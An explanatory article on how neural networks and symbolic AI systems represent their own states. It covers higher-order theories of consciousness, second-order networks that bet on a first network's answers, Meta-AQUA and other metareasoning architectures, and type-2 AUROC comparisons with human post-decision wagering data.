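# Second-order networks and self-modeling objectives in neural networks

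## What it means for a network to represent its own states

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples, such as naming the object in a photograph or predicting the next word of a text. Between input and answer, it passes through internal states that carry the information it uses to compute the answer. A small line of research, running from psychology and philosophy into machine learning, studies networks that also represent their own states, meaning that one part of the network carries information about what another part is doing or how far to trust it. A representation of another representation is called a metarepresentation. Researchers have tried to produce metarepresentations by attaching a second network to the first, and by training a single network to predict its own workings.

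A network that Geoffrey Hinton built in 1986 shows the difference between using a state and representing it. The network learned two family trees, one English and one Italian. Given a person and a relationship, such as Maria and "wife", it had to produce the person who completes the pair, Roberto. Each person had a separate input unit, so nothing in the input marked Maria as closer to Roberto than to anyone in the English family. After training, some of the internal units nevertheless responded to nationality, sex or age. *The radical plasticity thesis* (Cleeremans, 2011) grants that such a network is sensitive to nationality, but denies that it knows anything about nationality, or even that it has these representations. The information lies on the path from input to answer, where it can only affect the answer.

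Suppose someone adds a component that takes the activity of those internal units as input and indicates whether the nationality signal is strong or faint. Its output is about the network's own activity rather than Maria's family. In *How brains build higher order representations of uncertainty*, Peters and Azimi Asrari (2025) distinguish first-order representations, which are about the world, from higher-order representations, which are about first-order ones: how strong or noisy they are, or whether they come from the senses or from imagination. They also take a representation to be more than a statistical correlation. Some such condition is necessary because the activity of every layer in a network correlates with that of the layer before, so if correlation were enough, any network with two layers would represent itself.

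The first-order network does the main task. A second-order network takes the first-order network's states or performance as its input and subject. "Monitor" is a broader term for any component, separate or not, whose output tracks the state or reliability of another.

### Layers, gradients and transformers

A network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the previous layer's outputs by weights, adds up the products and an adjustable constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. The result is the unit's activation, and the activations of one layer together form its hidden state. If a layer receives the list of numbers x, its hidden state is h = f(Wx + b), where W contains the weights, b contains the constants and f is the fixed function.

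To train a network's weights, the designer first chooses a loss, a number that measures how far the output is from the desired one. The gradient gives the slope of the loss for each weight, which is how quickly the loss would rise as that weight increased. Training moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many examples.

An ordinary loss depends only on the network's output, so it doesn't directly reward the network for representing its own states, although the network may learn to do so if that helps with the task. If a designer adds a component that reads a hidden state, the gradient of that component's loss flows back through the hidden state into the weights that produced it, so training the component can change the state it reads. A stop-gradient prevents this by treating the hidden state as a constant when computing that loss's gradient.

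The transformer is the design behind today's large language models. It cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each token. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the list. The running total is called the residual stream. What an early layer adds therefore stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. Within a layer, attention brings in information from elsewhere in the text. For each token, it computes weights over that token and the earlier ones, then takes a weighted average of information from their residual streams. Another part of the layer works on each token separately. After the last layer, the output head turns the final list of numbers into a probability for every token that could come next.

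A transformer has plenty of access to its own states, because later layers take in what earlier layers computed and attention draws on hidden states at earlier tokens. But this access doesn't settle whether any layer uses those states as more than information about the text.

### The higher-order claim

The requirement for something beyond access comes from the philosophy of consciousness. People sometimes drive for miles with their minds elsewhere, and they must be seeing the road or they would crash. Some patients with damage to the visual cortex guess accurately about objects that they say they cannot see. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness*, higher-order theorists hold that a conscious state is one that the subject also represents, and that these perceptions lack such a representation. In David Rosenthal's version, the representation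 is a thought, roughly "I am in mental state M", which arises without conscious inference. This thought is usually unconscious itself, because otherwise each conscious state would need another conscious state above it, without end.

Brown, Lau and LeDoux (2019), in *Understanding the Higher-Order Approach to Consciousness*, identify two commitments that make a theory higher-order. One is that a first-order representation alone is not enough for conscious experience. The other, which follows from what philosophers call the transitivity principle, is that if a creature is in no way aware of being in a state, there is nothing it is like for the creature to be in it. This demand for inner awareness separates higher-order theories from global workspace theory, on which a state becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely. Brown and colleagues point out that broadcasting passes on essentially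 the same signal and need not create a new representation about that signal. Similarly, the residual stream passes one layer's results on to all later layers, but this need not create a representation about those results.

Applied to machines, the claim becomes a higher-order requirement: a system must represent its own states as its states, and not merely use them.

The shortest case for the higher-order view is Lycan's two-page *A simple argument for a higher-order representation theory of consciousness* (2001). Kauffmann (2006), in *State consciousness*, sets out its steps, which run roughly as follows:

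1. A mental state is conscious when its subject is aware of being in it. Lycan offers this as a definition.
2. To be aware of something is to have a state directed at it, with that thing as its object.
3. A state can have a thing as its object only by representing it.
4. So awareness of a mental state is a representation of that state.
5. So a conscious state is one that another of the subject's mental states represents.

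Lycan challenges anyone who accepts the definition but rejects the conclusion to say which of premises 2 and 3 is false. Some philosophers, including Fred Dretske, don't accept the definition. Robert Lurz accepts it but reads "aware of the state" as "aware of what the state represents", so that seeing the road consciously requires only awareness of the road. Kauffmann replies that this reading erases the distinction the definition was supposed to draw, because the absent-minded driver also perceives the road and is in that sense aware of it.

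Kauffmann's own objection is simpler, and it succeeds against the argument as stated. Step 4 establishes only that the state is represented. Step 5 adds that *another* state represents it, which doesn't follow from the premises. A state might represent itself, as Franz Brentano held in the nineteenth century. Higher-order theorists have further arguments against self-representing states, but they have to make them separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2014 paper in which Lycan gave up his perception-like version of higher-order theory. His main reason was that he had come to think some sort of attention to a first-order state is sufficient, and he saw little reason to regard attention as a higher-order representation.

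### Knowledge in a system and knowledge for it

Cleeremans's complaint about Hinton's network has a separate origin in the study of children. Annette Karmiloff-Smith noticed that children keep changing how they understand a task after they have mastered it. *Cognizers' Innards and Connectionist Nets* (Abrahamsen, 1993) illustrates this with a hypothetical child who has learned to draw a person. At first she can only run through the whole routine. Later, when asked to draw a man who does not exist, she can leave off a leg, and later still she can swap an arm and a leg. On Karmiloff-Smith's account, the child has recoded the routine so that she can handle its parts separately, a process called representational redescription.

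Clark and Karmiloff-Smith (1993), in *The Cognizer's Innards*, argued that the neural networks of their day stopped at the first stage. Dennett (1993), in *Learning and Labeling*, quotes their description of what such a network learns as "knowledge in the system" but "not yet knowledge to the system". Later authors usually write "for" instead of "to". Such a network can express its knowledge only by performing the task it was built for, and cannot extract one piece of that knowledge for another use.

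Both commentators doubted parts of the account. Abrahamsen suggested that the child might need no new representation of the drawing routine, because a new general-purpose process could use the child's existing concepts of legs and arms to find where the old routine divides into parts. If that is right, flexible use of one's own knowledge is weak evidence of metarepresentation. Dennett suspected that redescription depends on learning a language, and that it grows out of a small child's habit of muttering half-understood labels ("Hot!") while acting.

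The claim that standard networks do not explicitly represent or manipulate their own knowledge has held up better than the account of how children come to do so. McClelland (2021), in *Representational Redescription*, judged the claim still correct. He described work by Andrew Lampinen that partly overcomes this limit. In it, a pattern of activation specifies the weights of a target network, and another network learns to transform the pattern, turning a strategy for winning a game into one for losing it. But Lampinen arranged this transformation, and McClelland knew of no network that transformed its own knowledge unprompted, as the children Karmiloff-Smith studied did.

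In *Consciousness and metarepresentation*, Cleeremans, Timmermans and Pasquali (2007) trained one network on a simple categorization task and fed its internal states into a second network, which had to either reproduce those states or use them as cues for a different task. They claimed only a limited form of metarepresentation, in which the second network's internal states re-represent those of the first.

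### Measuring how well confidence tracks accuracy

Researchers can study such systems without settling what consciousness is. Brown and colleagues define metacognition as a cognitive process about another cognitive process, which includes both deliberate judgements of confidence and spontaneously noticing one's own mistakes. They stress that most higher-order theorists do not equate metacognition with consciousness, and that higher-order theory leaves open whether people can make metacognitive judgements about stimuli they never consciously saw. Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, count one kind of metacognitive monitoring among fourteen indicators of consciousness, but an indicator is evidence and cannot by itself establish whether a system is conscious.

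Metacognition is also worth studying for its own sake. Peters and Azimi Asrari cite experiments in which people whose confidence better matched their accuracy tended to learn faster. Psychologists study metacognition in simple perceptual decisions, where the experimenter knows the right answer on every trial, as in *Relating inter-individual differences in metacognitive performance on different perceptual tasks* (Song, Kanai and colleagues, 2011).

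Such experiments yield two scores. Type-1 performance is how well the system does the task. Type-2 performance is how well its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. A common measure of the latter is the type-2 AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Take five invented trials:

| Trial | Answer | Confidence |
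|---|---|---|
| A | right | 0.9 |
| B | right | 0.7 |
| C | right | 0.6 |
| D | wrong | 0.7 |
| E | wrong | 0.3 |

Type-1 performance is three out of five, or 60%. The type-2 AUROC compares the confidence of every right answer with that of every wrong one, which gives 3 × 2 = 6 pairs. A pair scores 1 if the right answer has the higher confidence, ½ if the two are equal and 0 otherwise. Trial A has higher confidence than both D and E, for 2 points. Trial B has the same confidence as D and more than E, for 1½. Trial C has less than D and more than E, for 1. The total is 4½ out of 6, so the type-2 AUROC is 0.75. Chance is 0.5, and an AUROC of 1 means that every right answer received more confidence than every wrong one.

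AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". As a cutoff moves down through the confidence values, the curve plots the share of all right answers with confidence at or above the cutoff against the share of all wrong answers at or above it. The area under the curve equals the pairwise score.

The type-2 score depends only on the order of the confidence values. Halving every number in the table leaves the score at 0.75, so a badly overconfident system can still do well. The score also tends to rise when the task gets easier, even if the system has become no better at judging itself, which makes it risky to compare systems of different accuracy. Nor is a good score alone enough to distinguish a metarepresentation from a readout, which is confidence computed directly from the signal behind the decision by some simple function. An ordinary image classifier has no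 second network, yet the probability it assigns to its answer often separates right answers from wrong ones well above chance.

### Two design routes

To judge in what sense part of a system represents the system's own states, one has to look inside the system and determine what that part takes as input, what its training rewards, and how the rest of the system uses its output.

One way for a network to represent its own states is to add a monitor, a second component that reads the states of the first-order network, which does the task, and learns to output something about them, such as whether the answer is right. *Metacognitive Networks and Measures of Consciousness* (Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans, 2009) describes several versions in which the second network learned to bet on the first one's answers. In two of them, the second network reads a unit-by-unit comparison between the first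 network's input and its attempt to reproduce that input. The first network's error, normally used only to adjust weights, thereby becomes a pattern of activation that the system can use. Whether the system does use it depends on where the monitor's output goes. If it goes only to the experimenter, it is hard to see how the first network's knowledge has become knowledge *for the system*.

The other route keeps one network and changes its loss. A self-modeling objective rewards the network for predicting its own activations, its attention or its later states. In the simplest case the network does its task and also outputs a guess ĥ at one of its own hidden states h, and training minimizes

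L = L_task + λ‖ĥ − h‖²,

where the last term is the squared distance between guess and fact and λ sets how much it counts. A monitor fits step 5 of Lycan's argument most directly, since one state represents another. A self-modeling network comes closer to the possibility that Kauffmann left open, though only loosely: the units that hold the guess are usually different from the units whose activity they predict, so the network as a whole represents itself while no single state does.

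The added term can fall because the network gets better at predicting h or because it makes h easier to predict. In the extreme case, a hidden state that never varies is perfectly predictable but carries no information, and only the task loss works against this outcome. A designer who wants simpler hidden states can let the added term's gradient reach h. Otherwise, a stop-gradient on h keeps the term from changing it.

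## Metareasoning layers in symbolic AI systems

Researchers in symbolic AI built programs that reason about their own reasoning, which they call metareasoning, years before Cleeremans and his colleagues attached a second network to a first. A symbolic program stores its knowledge in explicit structures, such as a rule that dogs bark at animate objects, and works on them with procedures that a programmer wrote. Its intermediate steps are readable, so a programmer can make the program record them and pass the record to another part of the program.

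### Three levels and two signals

Cox and Raja (2008), in *Metareasoning*, divide a metareasoning system into three levels. At the ground level, the system acts on the world. The object level perceives the world and chooses actions, for example by searching through possible chess moves. The meta-level relates to the object level roughly as the object level relates to the world. It receives information about how the reasoning is going (monitoring) and sends back instructions to stop, continue, change method or learn something (control). The psychologists Nelson and Narens had earlier described human metacognition in terms of the same two processes, monitoring and control.

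A program can monitor itself without using the results for control, as when it writes a log file that no other part of the program reads. It can also have control with almost no monitoring, as when a timer ends every search after ten seconds. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) counts a log or an evaluator as part of meta-control only if its diagnosis can select a different reasoning process while the system is running.

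### The value of a computation

The most basic control decision is whether to act now or keep thinking. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave it a mathematical form around 1990, building on an idea that Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, trace to two papers of 1968. Thinking pays only if it might change the choice of action, and only if the expected improvement exceeds the cost. For a single computation c, the value of computation is

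VOC(c) = E[max U(a | b′)] − max U(a | b) − cost(c).

Here b is the reasoner's current belief state, b′ is the belief state after the computation, and U(a | b) is the expected utility of action a given belief state b. Each maximum is over the available actions, and E averages over the computation's possible results.

Suppose the current best action is worth 10, and an alternative is equally likely to be worth 4 or 14. The alternative averages 9, so without further thought the reasoner should take the 10. If a computation would reveal the alternative's true value, the reasoner could switch when it is 14 and otherwise keep the 10. That averages 12, so the computation adds 2 to the expected payoff. It is worth doing only if the time and resources it uses reduce the payoff by less than 2.

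This formula accounts for only the next computation, which can make a reasoner stop too early. Suppose instead that the alternative's value is the sum of two unknown parts, each 0 or 6 with equal chance, and that each computation reveals one part. Learning that one part is 6 raises the alternative's expected value only to 9, so no single computation can change the decision, and the formula gives each a negative value. But with probability ¼ both parts are 6 and the alternative is worth 12, so learning both is worth 0.5 before costs. The full definition, given in *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021), therefore assumes that the reasoner continues optimally after the first computation. Computing this value is intractable in general, so practical systems approximate it. Hay and colleagues prove that the one-step rule never continues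 computing when the optimal policy would stop.

They also prove that an optimal reasoner's average number of computations cannot exceed the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. In the first example, perfect information is worth 2, so at a cost of 0.1 per computation the average is at most 20. A particular run can still take longer, and its total cost can even exceed the value of the decision. If the numbers of simulated successes and failures stay nearly equal, another simulation may be worth its cost no matter how many have already been run.

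A meta-level of this kind represents the reasoner's own states, since b′ is a belief state the reasoner might come to have. But it represents only estimates and their likely changes, not how the reasoner arrived at them, so it is little help in finding out why a piece of reasoning failed.

### How Meta-AQUA explains its own mistakes

*Introspective multistrategy learning* (Cox and Ram, 1999) describes Meta-AQUA, a program that reads short computer-generated stories and tries to explain the odd events in them. In one story, a police dog barks at a vase. The program's definition of barking requires an animate target, so it flags the event as an anomaly. It retrieves from memory the explanation that dogs bark when threatened, and hypothesizes that the vase threatened the dog. It finds nothing to confirm this and suspends the question. The story later reveals that the dog barked because it had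 detected marijuana.

While it reads, the program keeps a trace of its own reasoning as a graph. The nodes stand for mental states and processes, and the links show which state enabled which process and what resulted. For each stage, from noticing the anomaly to checking the explanation, the trace records what prompted the step, which strategy the program chose and why, and the result.

When the program receives the real reason, it compares it with the explanation it expected. The two differ, so the program classifies the failure as a contradiction, pauses the story and passes the trace to its learning component. The component uses the failure type to look up a template in a library of common reasoning failures. It fills in the template's variables from the trace and checks whether the template's conditions hold. The template that fits the barking dog example describes the program retrieving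 an old explanation that did not apply to a new situation.

Each template comes with learning goals. Here there are two: to reconcile the barking with the definition of barking, and to separate the two explanations so that each comes up in the right circumstances. A planning program then arranges the available learning algorithms into a sequence that achieves both:

1. Widen the definition of barking, so that its target can be any physical object.
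2. Generalize the new explanation from this dog and this vase to dogs and containers.
3. Store the general version in memory.
4. Re-index both explanations, so that an animate target brings up the threat and a container brings up the drugs.

The order matters because the first step changes a definition that the later steps use. When a dog in a later story barks at a refrigerator, the program finds no anomaly and predicts contraband before the text mentions any.

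In a third story, the program handles something close to forgetting. The dog barks at a rug, which is neither animate nor a container, so memory returns nothing. The trace shows that retrieval failed, but not whether the explanation is missing from memory or stored in the wrong place. Cox and Ram's notation distinguishes these cases by marking separately whether an item is present in long-term memory and in working memory. When the program starts to store the story's explanation as new, it finds a similar one already in memory and merges the two into a rule about hiding places.

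To test the system, Cox and Ram generated six sequences of stories, 166 stories in all. For each odd or interesting event, the program earned a point for posing a question, another for giving any answer, and a third if the researcher judged the answer correct. One version used learning goals to plan its learning. Another diagnosed failures the same way but ran the corresponding learning algorithms in random order, and a third did not learn.

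| Run | With learning goals | Random order | No learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 81 | 50 |
| 2 | 106 | 98 | 43 |
| 3 | 120 | 102 | 60 |
| 4 | 91 | 60 | 46 |
| 5 | 57 | 49 | 27 |
| 6 | 103 | 66 | 54 |
| Average | 93.67 | 76.00 | 46.67 |

The version with learning goals did best in every run, though sometimes narrowly. In the fourth run it gave 25 correct answers, compared with 7 for the random-order version and 1 for the version without learning, and it needed 8 learning episodes where the random-order version used 26. Both learning versions read the trace and worked out what had gone wrong, so the gap between them measures the benefit of planning the repairs. The experiment therefore cannot establish Cox and Ram's conclusion that introspection is necessary for effective learning. Measuring what the self-representation contributes would require removing the diagnosis and keeping the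 rest, a test they leave to future work. They also stress that badly ordered learning can be worse than none. In the fourth run, which they report story by story, this happened in one of 24 stories, by a single point.

### MIDCA and expectations about thinking

Cox later carried these ideas into MIDCA, an architecture for agents that act as well as read. *Computational Metacognition* (Cox, Mohammad and colleagues, 2021) defines the agent's mental state as seven entries: its current goal, other goals, plan, model of the world, detected discrepancies, generated explanations, and last action. The trace alternates these states with mental actions such as Plan or Explain. According to *How Metacognitive Architectures Remember Their Own Thoughts* (2025), a complete metacognitive cycle runs on the trace after every phase of ordinary thinking, and it starts by reading only the part from the latest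 phase.

MIDCA's expectations about its own thinking have three parts: a mental state, a mental action, and the state that should follow. One such expectation is that if there is a discrepancy before Explain runs, there should be an explanation afterwards. In Cox and colleagues' example, a gardening agent sprays herbicide on an invasive plant and kills the native plant beside it, because its model of spraying omits the effect on neighbouring plants. The dead native plant is a discrepancy between the world and what the agent expected. When Explain produces no explanation for it, the expectation about the agent's thinking is violated too. The meta-level then retrieves a template much like Meta-AQUA's and sets a goal, which may be to change the reasoning method, change the agent's goals or, as in this case, learn something new.

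This expectation requires only that an explanation exist, so a wrong one would satisfy it. If the agent had seen another gardener spraying nearby, it could have blamed that gardener, and the metacognitive alarm would not have triggered even if the blame was wrong. Meta-AQUA can detect wrong explanations only because its stories eventually supply the right ones.

### Soar and CLARION

MIDCA and CLARION, Ron Sun's cognitive architecture, both put their meta-level in separate modules on top of ordinary cognition. CLARION's metacognitive subsystem monitors the rest of the system and modifies its processing. *A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition* (Laird, Lebiere and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this design with the Soar architecture, which has no such module.

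In Soar, procedural memory, which holds the agent's knowledge of what to do when, normally selects the next action. If it cannot, Soar reaches an impasse and adds a substate to working memory, which describes the reason for the impasse and gives the agent a place to work on it. A chess agent that has run out of memorized openings can use the substate to try moves on internal copies of the board and compare the results. Once it settles on a move, the impasse ends, and the agent can learn to make the same choice routinely. The agent works on its own inability to choose with the same memories and procedures it uses for any other problem.

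CLARION and MIDCA give their extra modules access to representations of the agent's procedural knowledge, whereas Soar can reason only about what reaches working memory. Laird and colleagues accept that limit in return for efficiency and a closer fit with neural models of memory. Impasses also miss some errors, because an agent that confidently selects a bad action never reaches one. Their proposal would help somewhat by having every module output information about its own state, including its confidence. For example, a Wordle-playing agent might retrieve "tripe", notice that the word is rare but very familiar, and infer that it has probably been an answer before. The proposal gives examples like this one but no measurements.

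### What the designer supplies

Meta-AQUA's knowledge of its own reasoning is what Clark and Karmiloff-Smith call knowledge *for* the system, because the learning component can inspect the reasoning trace, find the faulty step and repair the knowledge behind it. The trace is also reliable, because the code that carries out each step records it.

But the program learned neither the format of the trace nor the meaning of its nodes. The node for a retrieval failure is about retrieval because Cox and Ram wrote both the code that produces it when retrieval fails and the templates that respond to it. Their choices also limit which of its own faults the program can detect. Their taxonomy covers failures due to knowledge, goals, reasoning processes and input from the environment, but the version they tested diagnoses only missing or faulty domain knowledge and poor indexing of it. The program would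 have no way to represent a fault in its diagnostic procedure. By contrast, a second-order network that learns to bet on a first network's answers has to learn its own encoding of the first network's states. The fact that hand-written symbols are explicit doesn't settle whether they could meet the higher-order requirement.

### Metareasoning over language models

Recent work puts similar layers over language models. *Meta-R1* (2025) uses one language model as the meta-level for another. The meta-level model plans before the other model starts, intervenes while it works and decides when it should stop. *MetaCtrl* (2026) leaves the reasoning model unchanged and trains a controller to choose among a fixed set of actions between stretches of reasoning. The controller is rewarded for correct answers and penalized for using more reasoning, so it learns the trade-off that Russell and Wefald calculated.

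*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that researchers in this area use "metacognition" for anything from confidence scores to written reflections on an answer, and that a model may carry information about the quality of its answer without acting on it. A useful test of metacognition therefore has to check whether that information changes what the system does next.

Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Thinking*, ran such a test at Meta. In their system, language-model workers do the task while a controller, running on the same model, directs them. In each cycle the controller updates a short written account of progress, proposes next steps, judges which is worth the resources it would use given the remaining budget, and assigns the work. This judgement is an informal version of the value of computation, because the controller is prompted to make it and uses no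 formula. Dahal and colleagues compared this system with one that used the same workers but chose each action in a single model call given the full history.

With a budget of 1,200 model calls, the controller raised GPT-5.5's score on ProgramBench, a test of reconstructing programs, from 63.7% to 71.5%. It also scored higher in the other eleven comparisons, across three models and four benchmarks. On a smaller budget, the extra deliberation could lower scores. At 400 calls, Opus 4.8 scored 56.6% with the controller and 62.7% without it. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of metareasoning, because the two systems also differed in how they stored and consulted earlier work. They also used different numbers of calls. The simpler GPT-5.5 system stopped after about 18% of its 1,200 calls, though its score had barely changed as its budget grew.

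The controller was sometimes much better than the workers at recognizing correct work. On olympiad proofs by Gemini 3.1 Pro, the workers' stated confidence had a type-2 AUROC of 0.55, close to chance, while the controller's verdicts had one of 0.88. The gap was smaller for the other two models. The controller reads only the text the workers produce, as an outside grader would, so its advantage is not evidence of privileged access to their internal states.

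The controller writes its account of the run in ordinary language, so it can describe faults that no designer listed in advance. Unlike Meta-AQUA's trace, this account is not guaranteed to match what happened, because no code ties the two together. Dahal and colleagues note that one mistaken assessment can mislead the rest of the run. Their system did worse than the simpler system on a set of chess problems, and the runs they sampled suggest that further checking had unsettled answers that were already correct.

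## Networks that learn to bet on their own answers

Meta-AQUA's designers fixed the meaning of its trace by hand. Axel Cleeremans, Bert Timmermans and Antoine Pasquali wanted a network that learned about its own states. To test one, they took a task that depends on how reliable one's own knowledge is from experiments in which people bet on their own answers.

### Betting as a measure of awareness

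In post-decision wagering, a person makes a decision, such as whether a faint pattern appeared on a screen, and then bets a small or large amount that the decision was right. She wins the stake if she was right and loses it if she was wrong. Persaud (2009), in *Post-decision wagering*, gives two reasons for using bets instead of questions. People may have no motive to report their confidence exactly, and betting for money gives them one. Words like "aware" and "confident" also mean different things to different people, while betting requires them to understand only how to bet.

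The inference from bets to awareness rests on a little arithmetic. If a person thinks her answer has probability p of being right, a stake of s has an expected gain of

ps − (1 − p)s = (2p − 1)s.

When p is above ½, the expected gain is positive and grows with the stake. So anyone who thinks she is doing even slightly better than guessing should bet high every time. In 2007 Navindra Persaud, Peter McLeod and Alan Cowey reported three tasks in which people did much better than chance but still often bet low. They concluded that these people did not know that their decisions were right.

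One betting task tested GY, a patient with blindsight, which lets people guess accurately about objects they don't consciously see. According to Scientific American's *Betting on Consciousness*, GY judged correctly whether a faint grating was present on 70% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance, but he bet high on only 48% of his correct answers. When he consciously saw the stimulus, he bet high much as other people would.

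In another task, volunteers memorized short strings of letters. The experimenters then told them that the strings obeyed rules, without saying what the rules were, and asked whether new strings obeyed them too. The volunteers were right 81% of the time. They bet high after 45% of their right answers and about a third of their wrong ones. When the experimenters told them the rules, their betting improved.

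The last task was a version of the Iowa Gambling Task. Participants drew cards from four decks, two of which made money in the long run and two of which lost it, and they bet on each card before turning it over. They usually drew at least 30 cards from the good decks before they began to bet aggressively. This lag disappeared when the experimenters stopped every tenth trial to ask participants what they knew about the game.

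### Caution and insight

The arithmetic above assumes that a pound lost matters as much as a pound won. Aaron Schurger and Shlomi Sher objected that most people mind losing more. If a person minds a loss λ times as much as she enjoys an equal gain, raising her bet from £1 to £2 is worthwhile only if p > λ(1 − p), or equivalently p > λ/(1 + λ).

Fleming and Dolan (2010) measured this effect in *Effects of loss aversion on post-decision wagering*. Thirteen people decided whether a briefly flashed string of letters was a word, then bet either 50p or a larger sum. The larger sum varied between blocks of trials, from £1 to £10. As it grew, people chose it less often after correct answers, although they were just as good at recognizing words. The average λ was 2.74. If we ignore the fitted model's curvature, a person with that λ should bet high only when more than 73% sure. GY could therefore have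 known that he was right about 70% of the time and still have bet low.

Persaud replies that control experiments on the same person can deal with differences in how people value money, and GY did bet high on stimuli he could see. But he was also more accurate on those, locating clearly visible stimuli correctly 90% of the time. This is well above the 73% threshold, so a cautious bettor who knew his own accuracy would also have bet high.

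A better test is whether the bets separate right answers from wrong ones. Caution makes high bets rarer after both, but does not by itself erase the difference between them. Persaud's figures for GY locating faint stimuli, reprinted in *Know thyself* (Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans, 2010), imply that he bet high after 16% of his right answers and 23% of his wrong ones. His bets in that task carried no useful information about his accuracy, which is stronger evidence of unawareness than the 48%. The volunteers who judged letter strings had some insight, since they bet high more often when they were right. But the size of the stakes can affect this test too. Fleming and Dolan found that, for the hardest words, a measure of how well bets separated right answers from wrong ones fell from 0.91 to 0.50 when the high stake rose from £1 to £10.

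Dienes and Seth (2009), in *Gambling on the unconscious*, tested whether betting measures conscious knowledge better than asking people how confident they are. Seventy students learned an artificial grammar. Forty bet one or two sweets on each judgement, and the other thirty said whether they were guessing or sure to some degree. Bets distinguished right judgements from wrong ones no better than verbal answers did. Bettors chose the low option, one sweet, on 63% of trials, while students who answered verbally said they were guessing on 46%. Risk-averse students also seemed to have less conscious knowledge than others when they bet, but not when they answered verbally.

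Dienes and Seth tested thirty more students with no risk of losing. Each student could rely on her own judgement or turn over one of two shuffled cards, one of which won a sweet. The students chose the card on 28% of trials, and on those trials their judgements were right 58% of the time. So they knew something about the grammar even when they thought their judgement was no better than a random draw. Persaud's conclusion that people can have knowledge without knowing that they have it holds in this task, although his method is not the best way to show it.

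Other critics doubted that bets could measure awareness at all. Anil Seth argued that no behaviour measures conscious experience directly. Colin Clifford and colleagues showed that a model that uses one sensory signal for both the decision and the bet can reproduce GY's behaviour. Persaud answered that if GY used the same information for both, he used it well for the decision but not for the bet, which is hard to explain unless he lacked awareness. Loss aversion could explain the 48% without a lack of awareness, but it does not explain GY's uninformative bets on where a stimulus was.

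Dienes and Seth add that simple learning algorithms can learn to bet well without being conscious. Their example is the first betting network that Cleeremans and his colleagues built.

### The digit networks of 2007

*Consciousness and metarepresentation* describes two simulations in which a first-order network learns to recognize digits. In one, the first-order network has 20 input units for the shape of the digit, 5 hidden units and 10 output units. A second-order network receives the activations of the 5 hidden units and learns to reproduce those of all 35 units. Cleeremans and his colleagues expressed each network's error as a fraction of its error before training. After 50 to 100 passes through the digits, this fraction was lower for the second-order network. They concluded that the second-order network was extracting information from the hidden units that was not available to the first-order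 network.

That conclusion is too strong. The two errors come from different tasks, and 5 of the second-order network's 35 targets were its own inputs. Because there are only ten digits, the hidden units also need only a distinct pattern for each one, from which another network can learn to fill in everything else.

The other simulation introduces betting. Its first-order network has 100 hidden units and identifies digits from the seven segments of a digital-watch display. The second-order network takes those hidden units as input and has two output units, one for a high bet and one for a low bet. It learns to bet high when the first-order network identifies the digit correctly and low when it doesn't. To model low awareness, Cleeremans and his colleagues reduced the second-order network's learning rate from 0.1 to 0.0000001.

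The second-order network's bets got worse for about 40 passes and then improved. At first the first-order network was usually wrong, and the second-order network mainly bet low. When half the answers were right, its bets were at chance. Later, when most answers were right, it mainly bet high. *Consciousness and metarepresentation* suggests that at the midpoint the second-order network gives up its safe policy and starts searching the hidden states for a way to separate right answers from wrong ones. But a bettor with access only to the overall accuracy p, and not to the hidden states, would show the same dip. Its best policy is to make the same bet every time, which is correct with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger, and that probability is lowest when p is ½. The reported curves therefore don't establish that the second-order network could tell right answers from wrong ones at the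 same stage of training.

### An error that the network can read

In 2010 Pasquali and colleagues simulated all three of Persaud's tasks. For blindsight and grammar, the first-order network is an autoassociator, a network that learns to reproduce its input at its output. If input unit i has activation xᵢ and the matching output unit has activation x̂ᵢ, a comparator unit computes the difference

eᵢ = xᵢ − x̂ᵢ.

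Fixed connections carry out this subtraction. Two wagering units then each take a weighted sum of all the differences, and the more active one determines the bet. Training adjusts only the weights into these two units, so that the network bets high when the first-order response is right and low when it is wrong.

In the blindsight simulation, 15 networks learned simultaneously to identify a stimulus's position and to bet on their answers. Pasquali and colleagues then tested them on the patterns they had learned, and on the same patterns with added noise to represent stimuli that GY could not consciously see. They chose not to cut the connections between the two networks, because that would obviously have separated bets from performance.

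A second-order network that trains alongside the first might learn only which particular inputs to bet high on. To rule this out in the grammar simulation, Pasquali and colleagues first trained both networks on random patterns. The first-order network learned from only half of these patterns, so its output matched its input only some of the time. The second-order network learned to bet high on a match and low on a mismatch. The researchers then reset the first-order network to its initial weights, froze the second-order network, and trained the first-order network on letter strings. Short training modeled volunteers who did not know the rules, and long training modeled those who did. Because the second-order network was frozen, it had to apply what it had learned from random patterns to letter strings it had not been trained on.

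### Recounting the bets

Pasquali and colleagues measure the share of "advantageous" wagers, meaning high bets on right answers and low bets on wrong ones. In the blindsight simulation, accuracy was 78.5% with noise and 80% without it, but the share of advantageous wagers was 48.5% with noise and 66% without it. In the grammar simulation, longer training raised accuracy from 72% to 98% and advantageous wagers from 56% to 65%. The researchers describe the 48.5% as chance and conclude that the networks reproduce the human pattern of performing well but betting poorly.

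Their tables list how many right and wrong answers received each bet, so we can calculate the rate of high bets after right answers and after wrong answers. With only two levels of confidence, the type-2 AUROC is ½ plus half the difference between these rates.

| Bettor and condition | Correct | Advantageous bets | High when right | High when wrong | Type-2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, noisy patterns | 78.5% | 48.5% | 37% | 9% | 0.64 |
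| GY, faint stimuli | 74% | 32% | 16% | 23% | 0.47 |
| Network, clean patterns | 80% | 66% | 63% | 23% | 0.70 |
| GY, clear stimuli | 90% | 80% | 80% | 20% | 0.80 |
| Network, short training | 72% | 56% | 51% | 30% | 0.60 |
| Volunteers, rules unknown | 80.5% | 49% | 45% | 33% | 0.56 |
| Network, long training | 98% | 65% | 65% | 25% | 0.70 |
| Volunteers, rules known | 73% | 73% | 73% | 27% | 0.73 |

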